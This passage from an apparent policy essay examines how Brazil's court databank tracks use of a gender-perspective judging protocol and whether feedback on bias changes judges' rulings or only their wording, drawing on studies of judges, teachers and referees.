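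Each court chooses which rulings to enter in the databank, and they appear online within minutes without review by the CNJ. Hill and Barbosa searched it in August 2025 and found 548 civil rulings by state courts. Eleven state courts had no matching entries. São Paulo had received about 13 times as many civil cases as Maranhão that year but had entered fewer than a tenth as many rulings, so Maranhão had entered more than 100 times as many rulings per case. Hill and Barbosa conclude that the low numbers reflect poor indexing more than neglect of the protocol.

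Araújo and Pessoa (2026), in *Entre a norma e a prática*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same databank. They found 550 rulings in family and civil law, took this as proof that judges were ignoring the protocol, and suggested coercive measures against those who do not apply it. Indexing better explains the huge differences between courts. The databank also cannot show how often judges use the protocol, because it contains only the rulings that someone chose to enter and does not record cases in which a judge should have applied the protocol and did not. Penalties based on it would mostly fall on courts whose staff had not filled in the forms.

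Outsiders cannot check most of the entries either, since 477 of the 548 rulings were under seal. Hill and Barbosa read the 67 distinct rulings that were open. In some, the protocol played no clear part. In one from Paraná, it led the court to shift the burden of proof from a woman to her former husband on the ground that he had better access to the evidence.

Software could improve this monitoring at low cost. The CNJ could draw a random sample of family rulings, including sealed ones, and use a simple search to find those that cite the protocol. Experts would then read some rulings that cite it and some that do not, because a judge can cite the protocol and still rely on a stereotype, or follow its advice without mentioning it.

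### Feedback to judges

Chen ends his 2018 paper on detecting human-rights abuses by asking whether judges would become less biased if they saw the research on judicial bias. He does not answer, but he describes an economics course that changed how American judges wrote and ruled. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended it. Afterwards they used more economic language and shifted their votes in economics cases by 10%. When judges gained more discretion over sentencing, those who had taken the course gave sentences 20% longer than their colleagues did.

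Judges chose whether to attend, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of judge who signed up. Still, the results suggest that training can affect rulings as well as wording. The effect may be harmful, since Chen reports that the trained judges widened racial and gender disparities in sentencing.

The best evidence on personal feedback comes from outside the courts. In *Revealing Stereotypes* (2024), Alberto Alesina and colleagues studied Italian teachers, who gave immigrant pupils lower grades than equally able Italian pupils. The gap shrank when teachers learned their own scores on a test of unconscious stereotypes before grading. Teachers with the strongest negative stereotypes responded to their own scores but not to general advice about bias. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Devin Pope, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that American basketball referees stopped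 favouring players of their own race after the press reported research on this bias.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers measured grades and fouls, which are decisions. A text audit measures how a judge explains a decision, and an explanation is much easier to change. In this invented example, judges receive feedback about treating a late report of abuse as a reason to disbelieve a mother.

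| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that give late reporting as a reason for disbelief | 30% | 5% |
| Mothers disbelieved after reporting at once | 40% | 40% |
| Mothers disbelieved after reporting late | 60% | 60% |

A classifier would record a great improvement, although the judges still disbelieve mothers who report late just as often.

Feedback may help if it comes while the judge can still change the decision. Sargeant reports that Lord Justice Birss, the senior judge responsible for AI in England and Wales, has used an AI assistant to find inconsistencies in his draft judgments. A judge could use a similar tool to check a draft for stereotypes. The tool should prompt the judge to identify the evidence for a finding rather than suggest softer wording. A question such as "Why does the delay make her account less credible?" could lead the judge to reconsider.

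Feedback about rulings is harder to evade but poses a greater risk to judicial independence. A judge who learns that she disbelieves mothers more often than her colleagues do might re-examine how she weighs evidence. She might also believe the next few mothers just to improve her figures, and a father could then lose contact with his child because of a statistic about other families.

A court could find out which response is more common by giving private feedback to a randomly chosen half of the judges who volunteer. Experts who did not know which judges had received it would then compare both groups' rulings with the case files. The trial would need about 390 cases of mothers who report late in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often judges disbelieve them. It would need more if judges differ greatly.
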